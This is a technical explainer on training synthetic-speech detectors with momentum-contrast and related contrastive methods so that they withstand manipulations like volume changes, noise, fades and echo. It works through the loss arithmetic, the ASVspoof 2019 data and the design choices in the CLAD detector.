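# Contrastive learning for audio encoders that withstand signal manipulation

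## Why small changes to a recording defeat detectors

Synthetic-speech detectors decide whether a recording comes from a real person (bona fide speech) or from a machine. The machine may be a text-to-speech system, which reads written text aloud, or a voice-conversion system, which turns one speaker's voice into another's. Many detectors do well on audio straight from such a system but fail when somebody turns the volume down, fades the ending, adds background noise or saves the file in a compressed format. Researchers call these changes manipulations. Engineers try to make detectors insensitive to them with contrastive learning, which trains a neural network to produce nearly the same output for two altered copies of one recording while keeping the outputs for different recordings apart. It is an open question how far this insensitivity extends to changes that were not included in training.

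The errors can be expensive. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, describe a 2019 case in which scammers used a clone of an executive's voice to persuade a British energy company to transfer $243,000. Listeners don't reliably catch fakes. In one large online experiment that the survey reviews, they spotted about 73% of fakes. In another, which used clones from a commercial system, people correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

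### From samples to a score

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that measure the air pressure at a microphone at regular intervals. In order of time, these samples form the waveform. At 16 kHz, one second of speech takes 16,000 samples, and at 16 bits per sample, each is a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. The detector in *CLAD* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes exactly 64,600 samples, or about four seconds, so they repeat shorter recordings and cut longer ones to fit.

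According to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026), all current detectors have two parts, a feature extractor and a classifier. A feature extractor that is a neural network is called an encoder. It turns the recording into a vector z, a much shorter list of numbers called the recording's representation. Older detectors instead used formulas that experts designed by hand to summarise the energy at each frequency. RawNet2 and AASIST, two widely used networks, learn their own filters directly from the audio samples. The classifier reduces z to a single score. In the simplest case, the score is w·z + b, a weighted sum of the entries of z plus a constant. The detector classifies the recording as real if the score is above a chosen threshold.

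Halving the volume of a recording changes every sample except those that are exactly zero. Three neighbouring samples of 1,200, −800 and 400, for example, become 600, −400 and 200. A listener hears the same words in the same voice, slightly quieter. The drop is about 6 decibels, but it sounds much smaller than a halving because the ear responds to loudness roughly logarithmically. The network does not apply a logarithm unless its designers build one in.

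Halving a recording's volume can flip a detector's decision. Suppose a toy detector has an encoder that halves z when the volume halves, a constant b of 2, and a threshold of 0. A fake recording with w·z = −3 scores −3 + 2 = −1, so the detector rejects it. At half volume, w·z becomes −1.5 but b is still 2, so the score rises to +0.5 and the fake passes. Real networks add constants and cut off negative values at many layers, so their scores change less predictably, but the cause is the same: only some of the arithmetic scales with the volume.

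Ordinary training does little to prevent this. It rewards any cue that separates the real recordings in the training set from the fake ones, including cues unrelated to how a machine produces speech. King cites one finding that intensity differed considerably between real and fake speech in a challenge dataset, and another that real recordings in two popular datasets tend to begin and end with longer silences. A detector can score very well by relying on these incidental differences, but a manipulation can easily remove them.

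Changes in volume alone are easy to correct by dividing every recording by its loudest sample before it reaches the encoder. Other manipulations are harder to undo. A fade multiplies each sample by a different factor, noise adds a new random number to each, and lossy compression permanently discards information. No single formula undoes all of these, so researchers try to train the encoder to be insensitive to them.

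### Counting the errors

At a given threshold, a detector's false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of fake recordings it passes as real, and its false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of real recordings it calls fake. The table below shows the toy detector's scores for five real and five fake recordings. The last column shows the scores after an attacker has halved the volume of the fakes.

| Recordings | Original scores | Scores after the attack |
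|---|---|---|
| Five real | 4, 3, 2.5, 1.5, −0.5 | 4, 3, 2.5, 1.5, −0.5 |
| Five fake | 0.6, −1, −2.4, −3, −4 | 1.3, 0.5, −0.2, −0.5, −1 |

With the threshold at 0, the detector accepts one of the original five fakes (FAR 20%) and rejects one real recording (FRR 20%). Raising the threshold to 2 stops every fake (FAR 0%) but rejects two real recordings (FRR 40%). Lowering it to −1.5 does the reverse. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where FAR and FRR are equal, here 20%. With the EER, researchers can compare detectors by a single number without first agreeing on a threshold.

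After the attack, two of the five fakes score above 0, so the FAR at the old threshold doubles to 40%. The EER stays at 20%, because recomputing it on the manipulated recordings moves the threshold up to about 1, where one fake still passes and one real recording still fails. A deployed detector cannot adjust its threshold after each attack, so Wu and colleagues fix theirs at the EER point on unmanipulated audio and use the FAR as their main measure of an attack's success.

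The EER is still the usual metric. Delgado, Evans and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *ASVspoof 2021* that international standards for biometric testing have deprecated it, but still use it to rank entries in their deepfake task. It is also the primary metric of *RADAR Challenge 2026* (2026), a competition on speech that has gone through undisclosed media processing. An EER measured on manipulated audio shows whether some threshold can still separate real from fake scores, but not whether the threshold already in use still works.

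### Invariance, and how a network can fake it

An encoder f is invariant to a manipulation t if f(t(x)) ≈ f(x) for a recording x, meaning that the representation stays nearly the same when the manipulation changes the samples. With the simple classifier above, this keeps the detector's score steady, because the score can change by at most the length of the weight vector w times the distance between f(t(x)) and f(x). If w has length 5 and the representation moves by 0.1, the score changes by at most 0.5, so a fake that scored −1 stays below 0 and is still detected.

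Invariance alone does not make an encoder useful, though. An encoder that outputs the same vector for every input satisfies f(t(x)) = f(x) for every manipulation t, but gives the classifier no information. Training that only pulls copies together can produce this solution, which researchers call collapse. Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, identified the problem and added a term that pushes other pairs apart. Training minimizes a quantity called the loss, to which a similar pair at distance D contributes ½D². A dissimilar pair contributes ½(m − D)² if it lies closer than a margin m, and zero otherwise. With m = 1, a similar pair at distance 0.4 adds 0.08 to the loss and a dissimilar pair at the same distance adds 0.18. The constant encoder puts every pair at distance zero, so each dissimilar pair adds 0.5, the maximum.

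In one experiment with handwritten digits, researchers shifted images of 4s and 9s sideways by three or six pixels and trained a network to place each image on a plane. When they counted images as similar if their pixels were close, the images formed five clusters, one for each position, because a shifted 4 differs from the original in a great many pixels. When they instead counted shifted copies as similar, the network placed the copies together. The experimenters had to specify that a shift doesn't matter, because the network couldn't have learned this from the pixels alone. Similarly, whoever trains an audio encoder has to specify that speech at half volume counts as similar to the original.

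Contrastive learning became a leading way to train image networks without human labels around 2020. In *A Survey on Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Jaiswal, Zaki Zadeh and colleagues (2020) describe the common method, which is to crop, recolour or blur an image, treat the result as a match for the original (a positive pair), and treat other images as mismatches (negatives). Methods such as SimCLR and momentum contrast (MoCo) performed nearly as well as networks trained with labels on ImageNet, a standard image collection. They also warn that any such alteration can help or harm, depending on the task. Learning to ignore rotation helps with aerial photographs, for example, but ruins a program that has to work out which way up a picture goes.

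*From Objectives to Applications* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) traces two forms of contrastive training in audio research. Contrastive predictive coding and wav2vec train a network to tell the true continuation of a recording from false ones, while COLA and CLAR compare different views of the same clip. Most of this work aimed at general-purpose representations, and Wu and colleagues later applied MoCo to detecting fake speech. The warning about rotation applies strongly to that task. Xu and colleagues list background noise and channel distortion among the things that contrastive training suppresses, and King's review finds that the best detectors work mainly by picking up low-level flaws in the waveform. An encoder that learns to ignore small flaws may therefore miss the ones that reveal fake speech.

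### The ASVspoof 2019 dataset

Most experiments in this field use the logical access part of ASVspoof 2019, which Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019) document in *ASVspoof 2019*. "Logical access" means that the fakes enter the system as digital files, without passing through a loudspeaker, a room or a microphone. The real speech comes from 107 English speakers, recorded at 16 kHz and 16 bits in a studio with almost no echo. No speaker appears in more than one subset of the data.

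| Part | Speakers | Real | Fake | Real share | Speech generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20 | 2,580 | 22,800 | 10.2% | A01–A06 |
| Development | 20 | 2,548 | 22,296 | 10.3% | A01–A06 |
| Evaluation | 67 | 7,355 | 63,882 | 10.3% | A07–A19 |

There are 121,461 recordings in total, and nine in ten are fake. A program that called everything fake would be right about 90% of the time, so researchers report the FAR and FRR separately. In the evaluation part, one percentage point of FAR is about 639 fakes, and one point of FRR is about 74 real recordings.

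The generators use different methods. A04 joins pieces of genuine speech, A01 builds its waveform with the neural network WaveNet, and A10 combines two neural systems, Tacotron 2 and WaveRNN. Four of the six training generators are text-to-speech systems and two are voice converters. Of the thirteen generators in the evaluation part, eleven are new, and the other two, A16 and A19, reuse the algorithms of A04 and A06. The collection tests detectors on unfamiliar generators, but all of the generators date from 2019 or earlier, and the audio is clean. Delgado and colleagues kept the same training data for the 2021 edition. For its telephone task, they sent real speech and fakes from the same generators through phone and internet-call networks.

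### Three meanings of "unseen"

Papers in this field often claim robustness to unseen attacks, and the word covers three quite different situations.

A detector may encounter a fake from a familiar generator that has been altered in a way its training did not include, such as with an unfamiliar codec (a method of compressing and rebuilding audio). The 2021 telephone task tests this case because the transmission is what is new. Real recordings go through codecs too, so a detector can reject honest callers as well as accept fakes. Contrastive training addresses this case most directly, but even if f(t(x)) ≈ f(x) for every manipulation t used in training, it may not hold for others.

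Speech from a new generator poses a different problem from an altered recording. Wang and colleagues call such an attack "unknown", and King considers it the hardest problem in detection. Invariance offers no direct protection, because it relates two versions of the same recording, and a new generator's output is not an altered version of anything in the training set. Any benefit must be indirect, for instance if the training happens to steer the encoder away from fragile cues. Neural codecs, learned compressors that rebuild the waveform from compact codes, complicate the distinction between altered recordings and generated speech. Some speech generators use one to produce their output, and King expects ordinary calls and online video to adopt them as well, so the same traces could appear in both fake and genuine speech.

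In the last situation, the attacker optimises a perturbation against the detector, searching for a small change δ to the samples that makes the score of x + δ as high as possible. Wu and colleagues stress that this takes much more effort than a manipulation. Turning down the volume requires no expertise or knowledge of the detector, whereas an optimised attack needs heavy computation and either full access to the detector or a substitute similar enough for the result to carry over. It is also a harsher test of invariance, because training on randomly chosen manipulations makes the representation steady for typical changes, while the optimiser searches for changes that still disrupt it. Some attacks combine the two approaches. King describes Malafide, which passes fake speech through a filter, an everyday audio operation, but tunes the filter to remove the traces that identify a particular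 generator. Training a detector on random filters exposes it to this operation but not to its worst setting.

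## Training an encoder with momentum contrast

Momentum contrast (MoCo) trains an encoder to match two altered copies of the same recording. Given one copy, the encoder has to pick out the other from among thousands of copies of other recordings. The training program makes both copies itself, so nobody needs to label the data. He, Fan and colleagues (2019) introduced the method for photographs in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* and compared it to looking up an entry in a dictionary. One altered copy is the query, the representations it might match are the keys, and exactly one key is correct. Wu and colleagues used the same procedure for CLAD, but with manipulated speech instead of cropped and recoloured photographs.

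### One training step

MoCo uses two encoders with the same architecture. Training improves the query encoder, which later becomes part of the detector. The key encoder starts as an exact copy and then follows slowly behind. A queue holds K keys from earlier steps, which serve as negatives. With N recordings in a batch, the procedure is:

```
key_enc = copy of query_enc
queue   = K unit vectors

for each batch of N recordings:
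    q = normalise(query_enc(augment(batch)))    # N queries
    k = normalise(key_enc(augment(batch)))      # N keys, no gradient
    pos = similarity of each q to its own k     # N numbers
    neg = similarity of each q to every key in the queue   # N × K numbers
    loss = InfoNCE(pos, neg, temperature)
    adjust query_enc by gradient descent on loss
    key_enc weights = m × key_enc weights + (1 − m) × query_enc weights
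    add the N new keys to the queue, drop the N oldest
```

The two calls to `augment` apply randomly chosen manipulations, so one copy of a recording might be at half volume with rain in the background while the other has a fade.

Normalising divides each vector by its length, which puts every representation on a sphere of radius 1. The similarity of two vectors is then their dot product, which equals the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The loss therefore depends only on direction. The toy encoder in the previous section, which halved z when the volume halved, would do perfectly on this task because z and z/2 point the same way, yet its detector accepted a fake as real at half volume. Contrastive training alone does not make the vector's length stable, which matters if the classifier uses the vector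 before normalisation. CLAD controls the length with a separate loss that uses the real and fake labels.

The gradient tells the training program how a small change to each weight would alter the loss. In MoCo only the query encoder receives it. The key encoder's weights θ_k follow the query encoder's weights θ_q by the rule

θ_k ← m·θ_k + (1 − m)·θ_q

where m is the momentum. With m = 0.999, each key weight moves a thousandth of the way towards its counterpart at every step.

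The new keys enter the queue only after the program has computed the loss, so the other recordings in a query's batch don't serve as its negatives. Implementations differ slightly. MMSelfSup, an open-source library of such methods, updates the key encoder at the start of a step rather than the end. EasyCV, another library, stores the queue in a fixed array and overwrites the oldest block, so the queue length has to be a multiple of the batch size. CLAD's queue of 6,144 keys meets this requirement, since it holds exactly 256 batches of 24.

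### The loss in numbers

The loss, InfoNCE, treats each lookup as a multiple-choice question with K + 1 options:

L = −log p, where p = exp(q·k₊/τ) / [exp(q·k₊/τ) + Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/τ)]

Here k₊ is the matching key, the sum runs over the K negatives kⱼ, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction p is the probability assigned to the matching key. With 6,144 negatives, giving every key equal probability yields p = 1/6,145 and a loss of 8.72.

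Suppose τ is 0.07 and every negative has similarity 0.1 to the query. The table compares a matching key at similarity 0.9 with one at 0.6.

| | Positive at 0.9 | Positive at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| exp(q·k₊/τ) | 383,500 | 5,279 |
| Sum over the negatives | 25,640 | 25,640 |
| p | 0.937 | 0.171 |
| Loss | 0.065 | 1.77 |
| Strength of the gradient, (1 − p)/τ | 0.90 | 11.8 |

At 0.6, the matching key is still far more similar to the query than any single negative is, but the 6,144 negatives together outweigh it.

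Dividing by the temperature is necessary because cosines lie between −1 and 1. At τ = 1, the loss could not fall below 6.7 even if the positive had similarity 1 and every negative had −1. A very low temperature can also reduce accuracy. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, which introduced SimCLR, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) got 64.4% accuracy on ImageNet with τ = 0.1, against 59.7% with 0.05 and 58.0% with 1. They used the field's usual test, which freezes the encoder after contrastive training and fits a single linear layer to sort its outputs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

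Gradient descent moves the query in the direction

((1 − p)/τ) · (k₊ − Σⱼ wⱼkⱼ)

where wⱼ is negative j's share of the sum over the negatives. The query moves towards its match and away from a weighted average of the negatives. In the example, this push is about 13 times stronger when the positive is at 0.6 than when it is at 0.9, so training concentrates on pairs that the encoder still confuses. The weights wⱼ concentrate it further. At τ = 0.07, one negative at similarity 0.5 counts as much as about 300 negatives at 0.1. At τ = 1 it would count as one and a half.

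The factor 1 − p multiplies the whole gradient, including the push away from the negatives. Yeh, Hong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Decoupled Contrastive Learning* that this can waste information. When the two copies of a recording are nearly alike, p is close to 1, so the encoder learns little even from informative negatives.

### Which part of the loss produces invariance

The logarithm splits InfoNCE into two terms:

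L = −q·k₊/τ + log Σ exp(q·k/τ)

where the sum now includes the positive. The term −q·k₊/τ falls as the two copies of a recording come together. The logarithm falls as the query moves away from the keys in general. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, gave each effect a name and a measure. Alignment is the average squared distance between the representations of a positive pair. Uniformity is the logarithm of the average of exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between the representations of two independently chosen inputs, and it is lowest when the representations spread evenly over the sphere. They proved that as the number of negatives grows without limit, the contrastive loss comes to optimise exactly these two properties.

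The encoder learns invariance from the alignment term, which is the only term that compares two versions of the same recording. It therefore learns to ignore a manipulation only if that manipulation appears in the positive pairs. The uniformity term keeps the representation informative. A collapsed encoder gives every input the same vector. Its alignment is perfect, but its uniformity is 0, the worst possible value, whereas evenly spread 128-dimensional vectors score about −3.9. Wang and Isola found that collapse occurs when training gives alignment too much weight relative to uniformity.

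However, InfoNCE provides little gradient for alignment once the copy is clearly nearer than other recordings. Two unit vectors with similarity s are √(2 − 2s) apart, which is 0.45 for s = 0.9. A linear classifier whose weight vector has length 5 could therefore change its score by as much as 2.2 between the two copies, enough to turn many rejections into acceptances, even though the loss is only 0.065. Keeping the distance to 0.1, as in the previous section's example, requires a similarity of 0.995, but increasing the similarity from 0.9 to that level would lower the loss by only about 0.05. Harder negatives restore the gradient. If a hundred of the 6,144 negatives had similarity 0.7, p for a positive at 0.9 would drop from 0.94 to 0.15.

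It also matters which layer's output the classifier uses. SimCLR adds a small network called a projection head on top of the encoder, computes the loss on the head's output, and discards the head after training. Chen and colleagues found that a small classifier could tell original images from noisy ones 99.5% of the time using the encoder's output, but only 59.6% of the time using the head's output, where guessing gives 50%. Most of the invariance to noise was therefore in the discarded head. Image recognition was still more than ten percentage points more accurate with the encoder's output than with the head's. A speech detector that used the encoder's output would keep more of the fine detail that may expose a fake, but would also be more sensitive to manipulation. Wu and colleagues apply the contrastive loss directly to the encoder output that their classifier later uses.

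### Why the negatives wait in a queue

More negatives make the matching task harder, and in the MoCo experiments accuracy rose with their number. The simplest source of negatives is the rest of the batch, with gradients flowing through both encoders. But the computer then has to keep every layer's intermediate results for every item in memory until it has computed the gradient. Kaiming He and colleagues could fit a batch of at most 1,024 images on a machine with eight 32-gigabyte graphics processors (GPUs). A queue stores only the finished vectors, so their 65,536 keys of 128 numbers each take up about 34 megabytes at four bytes per number.

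The drawback is that the keys in a queue come from different versions of the key encoder. If that encoder changes quickly, a query's similarity to a key depends partly on when the key was made. The slow update is there to limit this. He and colleagues tested it on ImageNet in 2019 with a queue of 4,096:

| Momentum m | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | training fails | 55.2% | 57.8% | 59.0% | 58.9% |

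At m = 0, the key encoder is a fresh copy of the query encoder at each step. With the usual batch of 256, the oldest key in this queue was only 16 steps old, but that was evidently enough to harm training. If the query encoder stayed fixed for 16 steps, a key encoder with m = 0.9 would cover 81% of the distance to it, and one with m = 0.999 only 1.6%.

A lagging key encoder works better than an up-to-date one. He and colleagues attribute this to consistency, since old keys do little harm if they are all out of date in nearly the same way. A comparison with an older method, the memory bank, supports their explanation. A memory bank stores a representation of every training image and refreshes it only when that image comes up again, so its keys come from many encoder versions across the past epoch (one pass through the training set). It reached 58.0%, against 60.6% for MoCo with an equally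 large set of keys. Noticeable differences between encoder versions may also let the query encoder lower its loss just by learning to recognise new keys, because the positive key always comes from the newest key encoder and the negatives from older ones.

### Large batches instead of a queue

SimCLR makes two augmented copies of each of N images, passes all 2N through one encoder, and uses the 2(N − 1) copies of other images as negatives, without a queue or a slow encoder. A batch of 8,192 gives 16,382 negatives per pair, all from the same version of the encoder. Chen and colleagues trained on 32 to 128 cores of Google's specialised processors, with an optimiser designed for large batches. The advantage of large batches shrank or disappeared with longer training.

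With CLAD's batch of 24, SimCLR would have 46 negatives per query. Matching CLAD's 6,144 would take a batch of 3,073 recordings.

On images, SimCLR soon overtook MoCo, and MoCo v2 then overtook SimCLR. *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (2020) created MoCo v2 by adding SimCLR's projection head and stronger augmentation to MoCo. After 200 epochs with a batch of 256, MoCo v2 reached 67.5% accuracy, while SimCLR reached 61.9% under the same conditions and 66.6% with a large batch. The stronger augmentation alone raised MoCo's accuracy from 60.6% to 63.4%, so much of the gain over the original MoCo was unrelated to the queue. *Augmentations vs Algorithms* (2024) also describes MoCo and SimCLR as similar in most details, with the momentum encoder and the queue as the main differences.

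The momentum encoder is useful even without a queue. *Divide and Contrast* (2021) describes MoCLR, which keeps the momentum encoder but takes its negatives from batches of 4,096. The queue's main use is to supply many negatives on modest hardware, and researchers who study fake speech still use it. *Experimental Case Study of Self Supervised Learning for Voice Spoofing Detection* combines MoCo's queue with parts of SimCLR and COLA. In *Similarity Choice and Negative Scaling in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Sudan, Ali and colleagues (2026) add a queue spanning many batches when they fine-tune XLS-R, a speech network with 300 million parameters.

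### The leak through batch normalisation

Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal channel by its mean and spread over the current batch, so every output depends slightly on the other items in the batch. When several GPUs share the work, each usually computes these statistics on its own portion, so in MoCo's standard setup each image was normalised together with 31 others.

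This lets the encoder solve the matching task without learning anything about the content. If a query and its matching key are batch-normalised alongside the same examples, both carry traces of those examples. The keys in the queue were normalised alongside other examples and carry different traces, so the encoder can find the right key by matching the traces. When He and colleagues trained MoCo without protection against this, its accuracy on the matching task quickly passed 99.9%, but its usefulness for recognising images soon declined.

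MoCo shuffles the batch before distributing it among the GPUs for the key encoder, and restores the order afterwards. The query encoder receives the batch in its original order. A query and its matching key are therefore normalised with different items, so the model can't use shared batch statistics to match them. SimCLR avoids the same problem by computing the statistics across all devices. Layer normalisation is another option, since it uses only the values within a single item.

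Shuffling has no effect on a single GPU, because each recording is normalised with the same set of recordings whatever their order. This matters for speech detectors, which often train on small batches. AASIST, the network inside CLAD, contains batch normalisation, and a batch of 24 may well fit on one GPU. Wu and colleagues do not discuss shuffling. Anyone training a similar system on one GPU can split the batch into groups, normalise each group separately and shuffle recordings between the groups for the key encoder.

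### Reading the training curves

The loss can fall without the encoder learning anything useful, so researchers also track lookup accuracy, the share of queries for which the correct key scores highest. They may also run a nearest-neighbour check, which gives each held-out item the label of the training items closest to it in the representation. This lets them see, without training a classifier, whether the representation is becoming useful.

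| Problem | Loss | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse, with InfoNCE | Stays near log(K + 1), or 8.72 for 6,144 negatives | Entries of the normalised vectors barely vary between recordings |
| Collapse, with a loss that has no negatives | Drops at once to its best possible value | The same |
| Inconsistent keys | Swings up and down without settling when m = 0 | Lower final accuracy in milder cases |
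| Leak | Close to zero very early | Lookup accuracy near 100% while the nearest-neighbour check gets worse |

Collapse looks so different in the two kinds of training because negatives penalise it. With negatives, if all vectors are identical, every key is equally similar to the query, and the InfoNCE loss can't fall below about 8.72, the value for a blind guess. An untrained encoder may also start near this value, so the warning sign is a loss that stays there. Without negatives, identical vectors minimise the loss. Chen and He (2020) deliberately produced this kind of collapse in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*. Their method, SimSiam, makes the vectors for two copies of an image more similar, and normally avoids collapse by treating one copy's output as a constant when it computes the gradient. When they removed that step, the loss quickly fell to its minimum of −1, the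 standard deviation of each vector entry fell to zero, and accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 categories. With the step in place, accuracy was 67.7% and the standard deviation stayed near 1/√d, the value for vectors scattered evenly in d dimensions (about 0.022 for the 2,048 dimensions they used). They caution that chance-level accuracy alone does not prove collapse, because a diverging loss can also produce it.

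On ASVspoof 2019, the nearest-neighbour check should count errors on real and fake recordings separately, because even a collapsed encoder could reach about 90% accuracy if the check labelled every recording fake.

Even without a leak, higher lookup accuracy does not always mean a better encoder. When Chen and colleagues trained SimCLR without normalising the vectors, the encoder found the right match up to 92.1% of the time, but ImageNet accuracy was only 57.0%. With normalisation and a temperature of 0.1, it found the right match only 87.8% of the time, but ImageNet accuracy was 64.4%.

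### CLAD's settings and its printed loss

Wu and colleagues scaled MoCo down for a much smaller dataset.

| | MoCo on ImageNet | CLAD |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | ResNet-50 | AASIST without its final layer |
| Training items | about 1.28 million images | 25,380 recordings |
| Batch size | 256 | 24 |
| Queue length | 65,536 | 6,144 |
| Queue as share of training items | 5% | 24% |
| Age of the oldest key | 256 steps | 256 steps |
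| Temperature | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Momentum | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Epochs | 200 | 150 |
| Optimiser and initial learning rate | SGD, 0.03 | Adam, 0.0005 |

Wu and colleagues shortened the queue because a longer one would fill up with repeats of the same recordings. The oldest key is still about as many steps old as in MoCo, because the batch shrank by nearly the same factor. Keeping the momentum at 0.999 is therefore reasonable, although they reported no tests of other values on speech. After the 150 epochs, they discarded the key encoder and the queue and trained a linear classifier on the query encoder's output.

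The contrastive loss printed in their paper differs from MoCo's. Its denominator omits the positive, because it sums only over the keys in the queue and the matching key has not been added yet. In the worked example, this loss would be −2.71 for a positive at 0.9 and 1.58 for one at 0.6. It can be negative because the fraction is no longer a probability. The gradient changes more, because it loses the factor 1 − p and its strength becomes 1/τ, or 14.3, in both cases. For the pair at 0.9, that is about 16 times the strength under InfoNCE, so training would keep pulling the copies together long after InfoNCE had nearly stopped.

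Yeh and colleagues proposed this change deliberately, as a way to learn from fewer negatives. With a MoCo queue of only 256 keys, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 54.7% to 60.8%. Cutting the queue from 65,536 keys to 256 lowered accuracy by 5.9 percentage points with standard MoCo and by 0.4 with the modified version. Wu and colleagues don't cite that work or comment on the difference, and they refer readers to MoCo for details, so the omission may be a mistake in the formula. They have released their code, so anyone reproducing CLAD can check which of the two losses it computes. The choice affects how closely training pulls the two copies together.

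## Choosing the transformations for positive pairs

Contrastive training makes an encoder insensitive to whatever differs between the two copies in a positive pair, so the choice of transformations determines which differences the detector can no longer detect. The usual rule is to include a transformation t only if it leaves the correct answer y to the final task unchanged, so that y(t(x)) = y(x) for every recording x. For a detector, this means that real recordings must remain real after the transformation and fakes must remain fake.

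Whether a transformation suits positive pairs depends on the task. A song played a semitone higher is still the same song, so *Enhancing Neural Audio Fingerprint Robustness to Audio Degradation for Music Identification* (Araz, Cortès-Sebastià and colleagues, 2025) counts pitch shifting among the changes that a music-identification system should withstand, although its own training does not include it. A program that detects a song's key must not ignore the shift, because the key has changed. *Delayed Bidirectional Alignment via Disentangled Audio Semantics for Audio-Visual Segmentation* (Tian, Du and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to find the object making a sound in a video, using pitch shifts of up to 150 cents (one and a half semitones) in either direction. Slightly raising the pitch of a dog's bark does not change which object the network should find.

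Wu and colleagues leave pitch shifting out of CLAD. They argue that it can sound unnatural and make the speaker or the words harder to recognise, which would defeat the purpose of a fake. This is a judgement about what attackers will do. By the rule above, pitch shifting is acceptable for fakes, since a cloned voice is still fake at any pitch. It is harder to say whether it is acceptable for real recordings. Software that raises a real person's voice by several semitones disguises the speaker, much as voice conversion does, and whether the result still counts as bona fide speech depends on what the detector is for.

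A transformation can preserve a recording's label but remove the evidence for it. Very loud noise doesn't make a fake recording real, but it may hide everything that would reveal the fake. An encoder trained to match the noisy copy to a clean one can only use the information that survives the noise.

### The manipulations in CLAD

CLAD's positive pairs use eight manipulations, counting the two kinds of noise separately. Wu and colleagues apply all of them at random during training. The values below are from their tests. They refer readers to their code for the training ranges.

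| Manipulation | Operation | Values tested | What it disturbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | Adds a random number to each sample | Signal-to-noise ratio of 15, 20 or 25 dB | Quiet detail at all frequencies, and silence in pauses |
| Environmental noise | Adds recorded wind, footsteps, breathing, coughing, rain, clock ticks or sneezing | 20 dB | Detail at the times and frequencies where the noise occurs |
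| Volume | Multiplies all samples by one factor | 0.5 or 0.1 | Overall level only |
| Fading | Multiplies the beginning and end by a smooth curve | 10%, 30% or 50% of the recording at each end, with five curve shapes at 50% | The way loudness changes over time |
| Time stretching | Changes the duration but not the pitch | Factors of 0.9, 0.95, 1.05 and 1.1 | Speaking rate and the fine structure of the waveform |
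| Resampling | Recalculates the samples for a different sampling rate | 15,000, 15,500, 16,500 or 17,000 Hz | Pitch and duration, if played at 16,000 Hz |
| Time shifting | Moves all samples earlier or later | 0.1, 1 or 2 seconds | The position of each sound in the input |
| Echo | Adds a delayed, weaker copy | Delay of 62.5 or 125 milliseconds, at 0.2 or 0.5 of the original amplitude | Pauses, and the balance between frequencies |

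The noise is fairly mild. At 20 dB the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 15 dB about 32 times. The strongest fades alter the recording much more. A 50% fade covers the whole recording, so with a linear curve only the midpoint keeps its full volume, and speech of steady loudness loses two-thirds of its energy.

Adding an echo to a recording creates closely and evenly spaced peaks and dips across its whole spectrum. If the delay is D samples and the strength is a, the new recording is x[n] + a·x[n − D]. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, with D = 1,000 and a = 0.5, the echo reinforces frequencies at multiples of 16 Hz, raising their amplitude by half, and partly cancels those midway between, halving their amplitude.

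Resampling brings back some of the pitch shifting that Wu and colleagues meant to exclude. The network's input doesn't include the sample rate, so the network processes speech resampled to 15,000 Hz as if it were at 16,000 Hz, the rate of its training recordings. This makes the speech 6% shorter and about 112 cents higher. Speech resampled to 17,000 Hz becomes about 105 cents lower. Both shifts are within the range that Tian and colleagues use. Wu and colleagues note that resampled audio changes pitch and duration when played at the original rate, but don't discuss how this fits with leaving pitch shifting out.

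### Two segments of the same recording

Positive pairs can be made without manipulating the audio. *Contrastive Learning of General-Purpose Audio Representations* (Saeed, Grangier and Zeghidour, 2020) introduced COLA, which pairs two 0.96-second segments taken at random from the same ten-second clip. The segments contain different sounds, so the encoder has to match them by what stays the same throughout the clip, such as the speaker, the room or the type of scene.

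They trained the encoder on about two million clips from YouTube videos, froze it and fitted linear classifiers to its output. The classifiers identified 100% of the speakers in a set of 251 audiobook readers and 94.1% of acoustic scenes, but only 62.4% of short spoken commands. A network trained directly on the commands reached 94.3%. Words change from one segment to the next, so representing them does little to help the encoder match segments.

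Taking both segments from the same recording can help a detector. If a speech generator leaves traces throughout the recording, both segments contain them, and the encoder can use them to find the match. The serious drawback is that both segments also have the same volume, background noise and compression. The encoder can use those too, and nothing in training discourages it.

### Simulating rooms and microphones

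Some of the clearest evidence on manipulated pairs comes from music identification. In *Neural Audio Fingerprint for High-Specific Audio Retrieval Based on Contrastive Learning*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained an encoder to turn each second of music into a short vector, called a fingerprint, that a program can look up in a database. The query may be a phone recording from a noisy café, while the database holds the clean song.

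Their program makes each pair in a fixed order:

1. It takes 1.2 seconds of music and cuts two one-second pieces from it at random positions, so they are up to 200 milliseconds apart.
2. It adds background noise to one piece, at a signal-to-noise ratio between 0 and 10 dB. At 0 dB the noise is as powerful as the music.
3. It filters that piece with the recorded responses of a microphone and a room. A room's response is what a microphone there picks up after a very short click, including all the reflections, and the filter makes the music sound as if it had been played in that room.
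4. It converts both pieces to spectrograms, which show the energy at each frequency over time, and hides the same randomly chosen areas in every spectrogram in the batch.

With these pairs, the system found the exact position of 62.2% of one-second queries and 95.6% of ten-second queries in a collection of 100,000 songs. Without augmentation, each recording was paired with an exact copy of itself, and the system found 0.0% of queries at every length. Training on identical copies evidently did not teach the encoder to recognize audio recorded in a noisy room.

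Araz and colleagues rebuilt this system in 2025 and improved the simulation step by step. They tested each version on artificially degraded music and on microphone recordings from places such as bars, nightclubs and concert halls. The table shows the share of one-second queries that the system matched to the right track.

| Change, added to those above | Artificially degraded | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|
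| Original training | 72.2% | 33.6% |
| More varied noise, rooms and microphones | 74.4% | 39.4% |
| Only one segment per song in a batch | 76.7% | 45.5% |
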